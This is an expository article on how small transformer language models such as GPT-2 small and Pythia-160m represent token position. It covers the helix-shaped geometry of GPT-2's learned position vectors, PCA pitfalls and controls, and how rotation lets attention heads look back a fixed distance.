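# Geometry of positional information in small transformer language models

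## How a small language model is told where each token stands

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It has to represent both what those pieces are and where each one stands, since "man ate dog" and "dog ate man" contain the same words. Researchers have found that position leaves a regular geometric pattern in the numbers inside such models. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) plots the pattern in OpenAI's GPT-2, a curve resembling a helix. Two small models recur in this work, GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) and Pythia-160m (EleutherAI, 2023). They are almost the same size but take in position differently.

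### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, reports that the model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at a time. The same word can become a different token depending on whether a space precedes it. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space.

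Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a learned vector of 768 numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. This vector goes into the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what one layer adds until another layer cancels it. Position information that enters at the bottom of the model can therefore still be present many layers up.

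GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. LayerNorm comes before each of these steps. It subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and bias to each number. The subtraction and division turn both (1, 3) and (10, 30) into (−1, 1), so the vector's overall scale is lost. LayerNorm changes only the copy that the attention step or MLP receives, so the vector in the residual stream keeps its length.

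### Queries, keys, values and the mask

Each attention step consists of 12 heads working in parallel, with 64 dimensions apiece. A head multiplies the normalised vector at position i by three learned matrices (GPT-2 also adds a learned bias each time) to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight that position i gives to position j is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / 8) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / 8)

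where 8 is the square root of 64. This operation, the softmax, turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and a fourth matrix converts the average back into 768 numbers for the stream at position i. Queries and keys settle how much each position contributes, and values settle what it contributes.

The condition m ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without it, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

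### What goes missing without position

If the residual stream starts with only token embeddings, the first layer's attention from the full stop produces the same output for "man ate dog." and "dog ate man." The query depends only on the full stop, and each token's key and value depend only on that token, not on its position. A head that gives "man" a weight of 0.5 in one text also gives it 0.5 in the other, so the weighted average of the values is the same.

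Without a causal mask or added position information, a transformer cannot detect token order, however many layers it has. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that shuffling the inputs of unmasked attention shuffles the outputs in the same way, and the same is true of a stack of such layers. With the mask, a single layer still cannot detect the order of earlier tokens when it processes the last one. *Position Coupling* (2024), which trains transformers to do arithmetic, proves that a one-layer decoder without position information cannot distinguish reordered versions of a question when it produces the first token of the answer. If each digit is a token, "12+34=" and "13+24=" are reorderings of each other, so such a model must begin both answers with the same digit, even though the sums are 46 and 37.

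A second masked layer lets a transformer without positional encodings distinguish sequences that a single layer cannot. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, compares the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first, a can attend only to itself, while b can attend to both a and b. In the second, these roles are reversed. After one layer, the vectors for a and b therefore differ between the two sequences, although the output at c is the same. The second layer's attention from c averages over those vectors, so its output differs too. Irie traces the observation to 2019 experiments on models with 12 or more layers.

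The mask also provides a rough count of the preceding tokens. If a text opens with a marker found nowhere else and a head spreads its weight evenly, the marker gets a weight of 1/5 from position 4 and 1/100 from position 99, and the head's output changes accordingly. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) state in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the sum in the softmax denominator has i + 1 terms at position i, so the weights can depend on absolute position even where the scores do not. The signal fades quickly, though, and between positions 500 and 501 the marker's weight changes by about four millionths.

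A language model can predict text nearly as well with the causal mask alone as with learned position vectors. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with and without position information and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. At 125 million parameters, roughly GPT-2 small's size, the model without position information scored 22.15 and the one with learned position vectors scored 22.04. They also trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict each token's position from the activations of a larger model without position information. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer and much better within four layers. By the middle layers it was about as accurate as on a model with position vectors. Its predictions became less precise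 further into the text, which fits a signal that shrinks like 1/(i + 1). Models that fill in blanks have no causal mask, and their perplexity was 147 without position information, compared with about 4 with it.

The mask may still provide less than a full position code. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on data in which certain places in the sequence mattered more than others. Models with the mask alone learned this bias only at the beginning of the sequence, while models with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned it at both ends. Haviv and colleagues found that shuffling the earlier tokens raised the loss on the next one from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model relied on order, but a model can be sensitive to order without having an exact index for every token.

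### Two ways to supply position

GPT-2 supplies the index directly. Alongside the token embeddings it has a position matrix of 1,024 rows, one learned vector of 768 numbers for each position, and the stream at position i starts as

x_i = e(token_i) + p_i

Here e(token_i) is the token embedding and p_i is the position vector. Position 0 contributes p_0 whatever the text. The model learns these vectors during training instead of computing them from a fixed formula.

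*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary encoding, which Pythia uses. Inside each head, it rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, which makes their dot product depend on the distance between them. It adds no position vector p_i to the stream, which starts as x_i = e(token_i).

Comparisons also include two other schemes. Sinusoidal encoding adds a vector to each token embedding, as GPT-2 does, but computes it from fixed sine and cosine functions of the position. ALiBi subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens, without changing the vectors.

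### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes a list of 1,024 vectors with 768 numbers each easier to picture by finding the few directions along which the vectors vary most. It subtracts the mean vector from all of them, finds the direction that captures the largest share of the remaining squared length, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. The share that a direction captures is its "variance explained".

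The four points (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6) show how PCA can find an axis that explains more variance than either original coordinate. Their mean is (5, 5), and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The squared lengths are 18, 18, 2 and 2, for a total of 40. The first two points lie on the rising diagonal, and the other two lie on the falling diagonal, at right angles to it. The rising diagonal, which PCA finds as its first axis, therefore explains 36/40, or 90%, of the variance, and the falling diagonal explains the other 10%. Each original coordinate alone explains only 50%.

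Subtracting the mean matters when comparing figures from different papers. Without this step, the rising diagonal in this example would score 236/240, or 98%, largely because all four points sit some way from the origin in that direction. Ning and colleagues leave the mean in so that the origin keeps its place in their plots. Even a direction that holds most of the variance can have little effect on what the model predicts.

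### Why these two models

GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, but people still use it heavily. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card has shown about 10.1 million downloads in a single month. The model's weights are public and do not change, so anyone can repeat a measurement from 2023 on the same model. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, uses GPT-2 small as its demonstration model, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page offers sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations into more readable features) from OpenAI, Apollo Research and others.

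Pythia is better suited than GPT-2 to questions about training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 snapshots of each Pythia model, along with the training text in its exact order, so researchers can look for when a structure appears. OpenAI published only the finished GPT-2 and did not release its training text.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads per layer, width | 12, 12, 768 | 12, 12, 768 |
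| Parameters outside the embeddings | 85,056,000 | 85,056,000 |
| Sequence length in training | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Position | learned vector added to the stream | rotation of queries and keys |
| Order within a layer | attention, then MLP | attention and MLP in parallel |
| Output matrix | same as the token embeddings | separate |
| Public snapshots | 1 | 154 |

The matching parameter counts make the pair attractive for comparing position schemes, but the lower rows of the table show that the models differ in several other ways, so a contrast between them need not come from rotary encoding. Findings about GPT-2 also don't automatically carry over to other models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains why the model's heads put so much weight on position 0, and notes that models lacking one or another part of that mechanism also put heavy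 weight there.

### Comparing two activations

Most people who take activations out of a model want to learn something about the tokens: whether two words have similar representations, say, or which direction separates nouns from verbs. A common first step is the dot product of two vectors. For token a at position i and token b at position j, at GPT-2's input, it expands to

(e_a + p_i) · (e_b + p_j) = e_a · e_b + e_a · p_j + p_i · e_b + p_i · p_j

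Only the first term depends on the tokens alone. Position also affects subtraction. If the same word appears at positions 10 and 200, subtracting one of its vectors from the other cancels the token embeddings and leaves p_10 − p_200, which depends only on position.

A model without position vectors can still carry information about position. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, examined six-layer models with a causal mask and no position scheme. For each position, they compared two earlier positions and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. At the token embeddings, this happened about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer, it happened 80 to 95% of the time in trained models and at least 97% of the time in models with random, untrained weights. Neighbouring positions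 average over nearly the same set of earlier tokens, so their vectors are similar. The tasks were short digit puzzles, and the percentages may not hold for ordinary prose, but the averaging happens under any causal mask.

It is easy to mistake position for grammatical role. Someone might average the activations for the subjects and for the objects of a few hundred short English sentences, then take the difference as a "subject direction". In English the subject usually comes first, so the two groups also differ in position, and the direction could separate them perfectly while tracking little except how early the word came.

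## Measuring the shape of GPT-2's learned position vectors

One of the four terms in that dot product, p_i · p_j, does not depend on the text. It comes from GPT-2's position matrix, whose rows lie close to a coiled curve. Ning and colleagues credit Adam Scherlis (2022) and Adam Yedidia (2023) with discovering this shape. Scherlis noticed that single coordinates trace rough waves as the position increases, and Yedidia plotted the rows in three dimensions and found a helix. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) had already hinted at the shape by describing similarities between GPT-2's position vectors that rise and fall periodically, a pattern Lukas Finnveden had also noticed.

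### From the position matrix to a plot

Software may alter the matrix before analysis. By default, TransformerLens subtracts each row's mean from its 768 numbers. LayerNorm would remove this mean anyway, so the model's predictions stay the same. PCA centring is a separate step that subtracts the average row. Without it, one axis of a three-dimensional plot can point largely towards the offset that all positions share, leaving only two to show how positions differ.

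The analyst must also choose which rows to include. Plots of GPT-2 usually omit position 0, whose vector lies well away from the others. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this vector also drives much of the model's attention sink. An outlying row's effect on PCA depends on its squared distance from the mean. If 1,023 rows lie at distance 1 and one lies at distance 3, the outlier accounts for 9/1,032 of the variance, less than 1%, and the leading directions barely move. At distance 30 it accounts for 900/1,923, or 47%, and the first component points almost directly at it. This can happen with activations from GPT-2's middle layers, where the vector at position 0 is extremely long. For those layers, Ning and colleagues either drop position 0 or rescale every vector to length 1 before running PCA.

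Position 1023 is also an outlier, probably because training barely changed its vector. If training cuts text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, the last token of a block has no next token to predict, and the causal mask stops every earlier position from reading it. Changing p_1023 then has no effect on the loss, so the vector stays near its small random starting value. OpenAI did not publish its training code, so this explanation is an inference for GPT-2. It is consistent with a plot in *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, which studies a much smaller model with the same length limit. In that plot, position 1023 is almost exactly at the origin, and the other positions form a helix around it.

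With the rows chosen and the average row p̄ subtracted, PCA amounts to a singular value decomposition of the matrix,

P − p̄ = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the directions v_k. Position i's score on component k is (p_i − p̄) · v_k. The component's share of the variance is s_k² / Σ_m s_m², where s_k is the k-th diagonal entry of S.

Plotting the first three scores against one another shows the helix. Plotting each score against position is more informative, because it shows how many cycles each component completes and whether two components share a frequency. A Fourier transform measures this numerically by splitting a sequence of scores into waves that complete 1, 2, 3 or more cycles over the 1,024 positions.

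PCA can make identical shapes look different in two ways. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so a helix may appear mirrored. And when two components explain nearly equal shares of the variance, as the two components of a rotation do, the data determine the plane they span but only weakly determine the axes within it, so the shape may appear rotated in that plane. Comparisons between models should therefore use planes rather than single axes.

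### The helix and its exceptions

In GPT-2 small, excluding position 0, the first three principal components of the position vectors hold about 90% of the variance, and the points form a clear helix along them. A helix is one-dimensional, since a single number, the position, determines where a point lies on it. It takes up three components in PCA only because it bends and PCA counts straight directions.

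Yedidia's plots cover nine models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford trained to the same design with different random seeds. Eight show a clear helix, but in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest, it is only faintly visible, and nobody has established why. Stanford trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's private dataset, so the helix does not depend on one training run or one collection of text. Three dimensions capture more of the position vectors' variance in OpenAI's models, while Stanford's helices are shakier and have more loops. The cause of these differences is unknown, because the training settings may differ as well as the datasets.

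At the early end of OpenAI's helices, the points scatter away from the coil. Leaving out the first 100 positions removes this scatter and substantially raises the share of variance explained by the top three components. It makes very little difference to Stanford's models. PCA on the first 100 positions alone shows OpenAI's vectors spread far apart, as if the models distinguish the opening tokens of a text more sharply than later ones. However, PCA picks new axes for each set of rows, and the best three directions for 100 rows may differ from the best three for 1,023, so this plot is not simply a close-up of one end of the full helix. Fitting the axes once and projecting both sets onto them would give a fair comparison.

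The lengths of the vectors also vary less after the early positions. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured them in GPT-2 small, medium and large and found only moderate variation beyond the first 100 positions. Points on a perfect helix centred on the origin would not all have the same length, because the ends of the helix are further from the origin than its middle. With a radius of 1 and a height running from −1 to 1, the ends are 41% further away than the midpoint. Roughly equal lengths therefore mean that the helix is short relative to its radius or that its radius shrinks towards the ends. Some of Yedidia's helices vary in radius.

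### How many dimensions the vectors use

Other counts for GPT-2 are about 11 and about 30, and they differ from the figure of 3 mostly because of different cut-offs. Suppose the variance of component k falls off as 1/k². Three components then hold 83% of the variance, 11 hold 95% and 30 hold 98%, so the same list of vectors can produce all three counts. The figure of 3 is for the position matrix at the input, with the average row subtracted and a target of about 90% of the variance. A count that includes the tail of small singular values reaches about 30. The count of about 11 is for activations averaged over many texts, after the layers have added their own position-dependent output. Leaving the average row in can add one dimension to any of these counts, and dropping the irregular early positions can lower them.

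Like GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT have compact position vectors. These models fill in blanks and so read text in both directions, and both learn a vector for each of 512 positions. In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) ran PCA separately on the position vectors and the token embeddings of twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT, and counted how many components it takes to explain half of the variance in each.

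| Model | Position: top 3 | Position: top 10 | Position: components for 50% | Tokens: top 3 | Tokens: top 10 | Tokens: components for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| albert-base-v1 | 50% | 99% | 4 | 7% | 19% | 37 |
| albert-base-v2 | 44% | 100% | 4 | 11% | 21% | 39 |
| albert-xxlarge-v1 | 27% | 68% | 7 | 8% | 18% | 39 |
| bert-base-cased | 28% | 64% | 7 | 5% | 10% | 164 |
| bert-base-uncased | 25% | 62% | 8 | 9% | 12% | 185 |
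| bert-large-uncased | 23% | 53% | 10 | 7% | 10% | 238 |
| Sinusoidal formula | 28% | 52% | 10 | | | |

In all twelve models, 4 to 10 components account for half of the variance in the position vectors, compared with 27 to 238 for the token vectors. Some of that gap is expected, since a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens varies in more ways than a sequence of 512 positions. But position variance is even more concentrated in GPT-2 small, where the top three components account for about 90% of it, compared with at most 50% in any BERT or ALBERT model.

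The scores oscillate smoothly with position and come in pairs with the same frequency, like the sine and cosine that describe motion around a circle. In albert-base-v2, the positions make nearly one full turn in the plane of the first two components. Other pairs make several turns, and a Fourier analysis of the scores shows peaks at 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. The resulting shape combines several rotations, too many to show in a three-dimensional plot.

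Wennberg and Henter also found that the first and last vectors sit off the circle. BERT-type models always put the same special token at the start of the sequence and another at the end. Adding any vector to the first position vector and subtracting it from the start token's embedding leaves their sum unchanged, so training doesn't determine how the sum is split between the two. GPT-2 has no fixed closing token, so the different explanation given above applies to its last position.

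### How PCA makes spirals out of smooth curves

PCA tends to produce waves from any sequence that changes gradually, including sequences with no cycle in them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a fresh random direction:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

In a space with very many dimensions, independent steps are almost at right angles to one another. The dot product of the walk's positions at times i and j is then just the number of steps they share, min(i, j), if each step has length 1. PCA scores depend only on the dot products between the vectors, and the matrix that these particular dot products form has cosine waves as its eigenvectors. For a walk of n steps, the score on component k at time t is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's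 share of the variance is

ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component goes through half a cycle, moving from one end to the other, the second goes through one cycle, and the third one and a half. Together they account for 83% of the variance, even though the walk spreads evenly over thousands of dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projected paths closely followed the formula. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure drawn by two waves at right angles.

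Ning and colleagues reduced averaged GPT-2 activations to six components and plotted all 15 pairs. (They call the model GPT-2 Large, but the 12 layers they describe match GPT-2 small.) Every plot shows a clear pattern, which they take as a sign that the shape is high-dimensional. A random walk would also produce clear patterns in all 15 plots, which weakens this evidence.

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which shows that PCA yields oscillating components from smooth signals, and from signals that are shifted copies of one another, even when nothing in the data oscillates. They warn that very different datasets can share the same components, so the components are weak evidence of what generated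 the data. A blog post by Konstantin (2012) gives a simple example in which running PCA on 1,000 copies of one random vector of 250 numbers, each shifted by a random amount, produces sines and cosines.

Unlike a random walk, shifted copies produce paired principal components. Suppose the dot product of two position vectors depends only on the distance between them, so that positions 10 and 30 are exactly as similar as 510 and 530. Ignoring the two ends of the sequence, the principal components are then always sine and cosine pairs, and the rule linking similarity to distance determines only how much variance each frequency gets. Finding pairs in BERT therefore shows that similarity depends mostly on distance, but it doesn't show that training favoured rotation. Testing that requires looking at which frequencies hold the variance.

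An ideal helix and a random walk differ clearly on this point. The helix below has a radius of 1, heights from −1 to 1, and four turns.

| Component | Random walk: share | Random walk: cycles | Helix: share | Helix: cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | ½ | about 40% | 4, with a little drift |
| 2 | 15% | 1 | about 37% | 4 |
| 3 | 7% | 1½ | about 23% | mostly steady drift |

Most of the random walk's variance is in its slowest-changing component, whereas the helix has two components of similar size that oscillate together through several cycles. GPT-2 small's figure of 90% is close to the random walk's 83%, so it does little to distinguish the two shapes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also show that a walk with momentum, which changes direction more gradually, has even more of its variance in the leading components, so a smooth random curve could plausibly reach 90% without coiling.

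The BERT and ALBERT dimension counts are weaker evidence of a special shape, because all twelve models put less variance into their top three components than a random walk does. Any gradual sequence would be expected to be far more compact than the token embeddings, so that compactness does not support a special shape either. Ordinary smoothness would not explain the frequencies, however. In a random walk, a wave with 49 cycles is component number 98 and holds about 0.006% of the variance. In albert-base-v2, the first ten components hold practically all the variance, so a 49-cycle wave strong enough to stand out has to be among them.

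### Controls

Shuffling the rows of the position matrix can't serve as a control for a dimension count, because PCA ignores the order of the rows. Each component keeps its share of the variance, and the points occupy the same places. Only the line joining consecutive positions changes, from a coil to a tangle. Row shuffling can still help show that neighbouring positions have similar vectors. *Exploring Position Embeddings* (2026), a set of course notes, compares the similarities within GPT-2's position matrix with those in a shuffled copy. The two distributions can differ only if the shuffle breaks up the rows, because reordering whole rows doesn't change the full set of pairwise similarities.

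Shuffling each of the 768 columns separately is more destructive. It keeps the values in every coordinate but removes any relation between coordinates. If all the coordinates had equal spread, the top three components of the shuffled matrix would hold only about 1.4% of the variance. The figure for GPT-2 would be higher, because nearly all the variation in its position vectors is in one group of coordinates. If the top three components of the real matrix hold more of the variance than those of the shuffled one, the real matrix has some kind of structure. But a random walk would pass this test too, because the shuffle also destroys smoothness.

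A useful control has to be smooth without being coiled. One way to build it is to compute the average similarity between GPT-2's position vectors at each distance d, then fit a curve g(d) that matches how quickly the similarity falls at short range and keeps falling at longer range. The values g(|i − j|) form a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix G, which factors as G = LLᵀ. Multiplying L by a 1,024 by 768 matrix of independent random numbers, each with variance 1/768, gives a random curve whose dot products match G on average. Running the same PCA on a thousand such curves shows the share of variance, number of turns and amount of pairing that smoothness alone would produce.

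The choice of g determines what the control can test. If g includes the long-range ripples in GPT-2's similarities, the random curves will coil too, because g already contains the pattern being tested. The rate of decay also matters. If similarities halve every 50 positions, a formula from Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein puts well under half of the variance in the top three components, and GPT-2's 90% would look remarkable. If they decay much more slowly, the curve behaves like a random walk, and 90% looks ordinary. The roughly constant vector lengths don't distinguish between the explanations, because a random walk with a steady pull towards the origin also keeps moving but stays at a fixed distance from it in high dimensions, much as Gibson's measurements show for GPT-2.

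*What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* trained a linear regression to recover the position from the vector, using 512 positions per model and testing on positions held out of the fit. The average error was 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and 34.14 for BERT, while the sinusoidal formula gave no error. The result confirms that a linear model can extract precise position information from GPT-2's vectors. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the regression had 768 coordinates and only about 410 training positions to fit. If the vectors lie on a smooth curve, the regression can estimate a held-out position from its neighbours, so even a random smooth curve could give a low error.

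### Evidence from the raw vectors

The best evidence for a coil does not go through PCA at all. On a helix with radius r, a turn of ω radians per position and a drift of c per position, the dot product is

p_i · p_j = r² cos(ω(i − j)) + c²(i − m)(j − m)

where m is the middle position. The cosine term makes the similarity fall, rise and fall again as the distance grows. A random walk has no such ripple. Its dot products are min(i, j), and even after subtraction of the average vector they decline steadily in both directions from any starting position. The waves in its PCA plots have no counterpart in the similarities.

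Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) between all pairs of GPT-2's position vectors and averaged it by distance. The average follows a smooth periodic pattern in every size of GPT-2, even GPT-2 XL, whose helix is hard to see in three dimensions. The two-layer attention-only model shows a similar pattern, with dot products that first fall with distance and then begin to oscillate. Since that model has no MLPs, a helix can form without them.

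In GPT-2 small, the individual coordinates that vary substantially look like rough sine or triangle waves when plotted against position. PCA can't have created these waves, because the coordinates come straight from the weights file, but a single coordinate of a random walk can also look wavy by chance. Averaging the Fourier power over all 768 coordinates removes most of this chance variation. For a random walk, the average power falls smoothly, roughly as one over the frequency squared. A coil adds a peak at the frequency matching its number of turns, because many coordinates share that frequency.

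Smoothness alone is easy to find in other models. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a language model with 89 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and tracked its 256 position vectors over two epochs. Neighbouring positions came to have similar values in a given coordinate, with a clear correlation over distances up to 20. The coordinates were much rougher than the sinusoidal formula, and their individual Fourier transforms showed nothing as clean as its single peaks. Halvdansson also points out that, for vectors of length 1, a gradual decline in similarity is the same thing as smoothness, because

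‖u_i − u_j‖² = 2(1 − u_i · u_j)

A heatmap with a bright diagonal that fades on either side is evidence that the position vectors change gradually. The heatmap would also need a second bright band, farther from the diagonal, to suggest a cycle.

That second band is missing from many models with learned position vectors. Luo and Love looked at OPT, Meta's family of general language models, and found a GPT-2-like pattern in the version with 350 million parameters but not in the one with 125 million or those with 1.3 billion or more. Galactica, which Meta trained on academic papers, oscillates in its smaller versions and moves towards a plain decline at 6.7 billion parameters. CodeParrot, a GPT-2 design trained on Python code, also has ripples at 110 million parameters, but with peaks in different places. Luo and Love ask whether GPT-2's strong oscillations might be a training artefact rather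 than something useful. The similarities aren't enough to tell, but they show that not every transformer with learned position vectors ends up with a helix.

Luo and Love examined versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles, with the text running forwards, backwards or in scrambled order. In all three, the similarity between position vectors declines weakly over about 450 positions, dips below zero and returns to it, without the repeated peaks of OpenAI's model. The same architecture can therefore produce a helix, as it did when OpenAI and Stanford trained it, or a different curve, depending on the training.

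## What a curved position code lets attention compute

A model could store position on a straight line by writing the position number, from 0 to 1,023, in one of its 768 coordinates and keeping the other 767 for the tokens. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) describes this as what a human engineer might do, and leaves open why training produces a helix instead. Commenters on the post proposed several reasons.

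### Looking back by rotating the query

An ideal helix puts position i at

p_i = (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, ci)

where r is the radius, ω is the angle turned per position and c is the rise per position. Height starts from zero at position 0 here, which makes the dot product a little simpler than the earlier version:

p_i · p_j = r² cos(ω(i − j)) + c²ij

The first term depends only on the distance between the two positions, and it is largest when they coincide. An attention head can move that maximum. Suppose its query matrix turns the circular part backwards through an angle ωk, and its key matrix changes nothing. The query from position i then has the circular coordinates of position i − k, and its score with position j is

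r² cos(ω(i − k − j)) + c²ij

The first term now peaks at j = i − k. The same matrix works for every i, because rotating by ωk always shifts the position by k places. A commenter on Yedidia's post suggested this "look back N tokens" operation as the reason for the helix, since much of what predicts the next word lies at a fixed distance rather than a fixed position.

The height term grows with j, so it shifts the peak towards later tokens. With r = 1, one turn every 500 positions and a rise of 0.002 per position, the shift at position 500 is about 13 places, much larger than a lag of one. The head therefore has to shrink the height term. It can't remove the term unless something else distinguishes tokens a full turn apart, because the circle repeats and the tokens 1 and 501 places back would get equal scores.

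A straight line allows no such peak. The query's matrix can stretch the position and its bias can shift it, so the score has the form (αi + β)j. For a given i, this rises or falls steadily with j, so the current token or position 0 always scores highest. Sliding along a line is the same operation everywhere, as it is on a helix, so another commenter objected that a line should work as well. But if the head slides the query back to c(i − k), its product with the key is c²(i − k)j, which still has no peak at i − k.

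A straight-line position code supports a simpler computation. If β is positive and α is zero, each step back lowers the score by a fixed amount, as in ALiBi. A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street worked out which continuous, linear transformations of queries and keys make attention scores depend only on distance. These are rotation, exponential decay or growth, and some polynomial terms that can reproduce ALiBi, and each can be used alone or combined with the others. Only rotation leaves the vectors' lengths unchanged.

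### Why a slow helix blurs neighbouring tokens

Rotation can make a head score the previous token highest, but on a slow helix the neighboring tokens score almost as high. At one turn per 500 positions, ω is 0.0126 radians. With r = 1 and the height ignored, the previous token scores 1 and the tokens on either side of it score 0.99992. A gap of 0.00008 leaves the three tokens with practically equal weights after the softmax.

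The head would have to multiply its scores by about 9,400 to put half its weight on the previous token, even if only nearby tokens competed. Scores around the full circle would then span nearly 19,000, but the previous token would outscore its neighbours by only 0.75. The head would amplify by the same factor anything the token embeddings contributed in the same plane.

The gap is so small because a cosine is flat at its top, where it falls by only ω²/2 in one step. A wave's value for separating neighbours is therefore roughly its variance times its frequency squared. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) compares the waves in the sinusoidal formula to clocks, with fast ones to separate adjacent positions and slow ones to cover long ranges. Its eight-dimensional example has four clocks, and their one-step gaps differ enormously:

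| Radians per position | Positions per turn | Score gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 628 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.0000005 |

All four have the same radius and similar variance over a long sequence, yet the fastest supplies about 99% of the total gap. By the same arithmetic, a wave that turns once every 10 positions could match the slow helix's gap with about 1/2,400 of the helix's variance. The roughly 10% of GPT-2 small's position variance outside the three plotted dimensions could easily contain such a wave, so it may matter much more than its size suggests. It may also be mostly irregularity. Projecting every position vector onto the top three components and checking which heads stop working would help distinguish these possibilities.

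A head can use a slow curve with a smaller multiplier if it avoids the flat top by aiming ahead of the current token, at positions that the causal mask hides. Scores then rise through the recent tokens. At the steepest point they rise by ω, or 0.0126, per token, which is 160 times the gap at the peak, so a multiplier of 55 gives each token twice the weight of the one before it. The height, or some other signal, still has to lower the scores of tokens on the previous turn of the coil. The current token now has the highest visible score, so a head that favours the previous token also needs a way to lower the current token's score.

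In one very small model, position alone produces a sharp attention peak one token back. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines the two-layer attention-only model whose position vectors also form a helix. With the token embeddings removed, a first-layer head at position 8 puts nearly all its weight on position 7. Its scores for the current token and the token two back are lower and about equal, which is the pattern a rotated query would produce. A second head gives about 0.59 of its weight to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the token three back. Peaks this narrow imply that the model's position vectors contain much more than a slowly turning helix.

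With the token embeddings restored, the first head puts most of its weight on positions 0 and 7, and about 0.07 on each of positions 6 and 8. Part of the difference may come from normalisation, which stretches a position-only input to full length. The lookup also fails from position 1 to position 0, because the vector for position 0 lies off the helix and no rotation that works elsewhere maps position 1 to it.

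### Phase shifts in RoBERTa

*Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) has the clearest measurements of this mechanism in a full-sized model. It uses RoBERTa, which reads in both directions and has 512 learned position vectors, because RoBERTa trained at the full length throughout. BERT spent 90% of its training on texts of 128 tokens, so its later position vectors had fewer updates.

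They first checked that each of RoBERTa's heads responds to distance consistently across texts. For 100 texts, they recorded how much weight each of the 144 heads gave to tokens from 10 places back to 10 places ahead, and sorted the patterns into six clusters. Each head's 100 patterns fell into only one or two clusters. Some heads always favoured tokens to the left, others tokens to the right, and a few concentrated on the adjacent token.

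RoBERTa's position vectors contain waves at several frequencies, the fastest with about 60 cycles over the 512 positions. Four principal components explain 51% of the variance and twelve explain 92%. To see whether the waves affect attention, Yamamoto and Matsuzaki multiplied each head's query and key matrices and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that most influence the attention scores. In one first-layer head, the queries and keys along these directions form sine and cosine pairs, and each query best matches keys about 2.5 tokens to its left.

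For several waves to agree on a lag, each must turn by a different angle. A wave with f cycles over T positions needs a turn of

θ = 2πfΔ / T

to shift by Δ tokens. In RoBERTa, a lag of one token means 7° for a wave with 10 cycles and 42° for one with 60. The measured angles lie close to a straight line against frequency, as the formula requires. The waves then reinforce one another at the chosen lag and largely cancel elsewhere, which also removes the false peak one full turn away.

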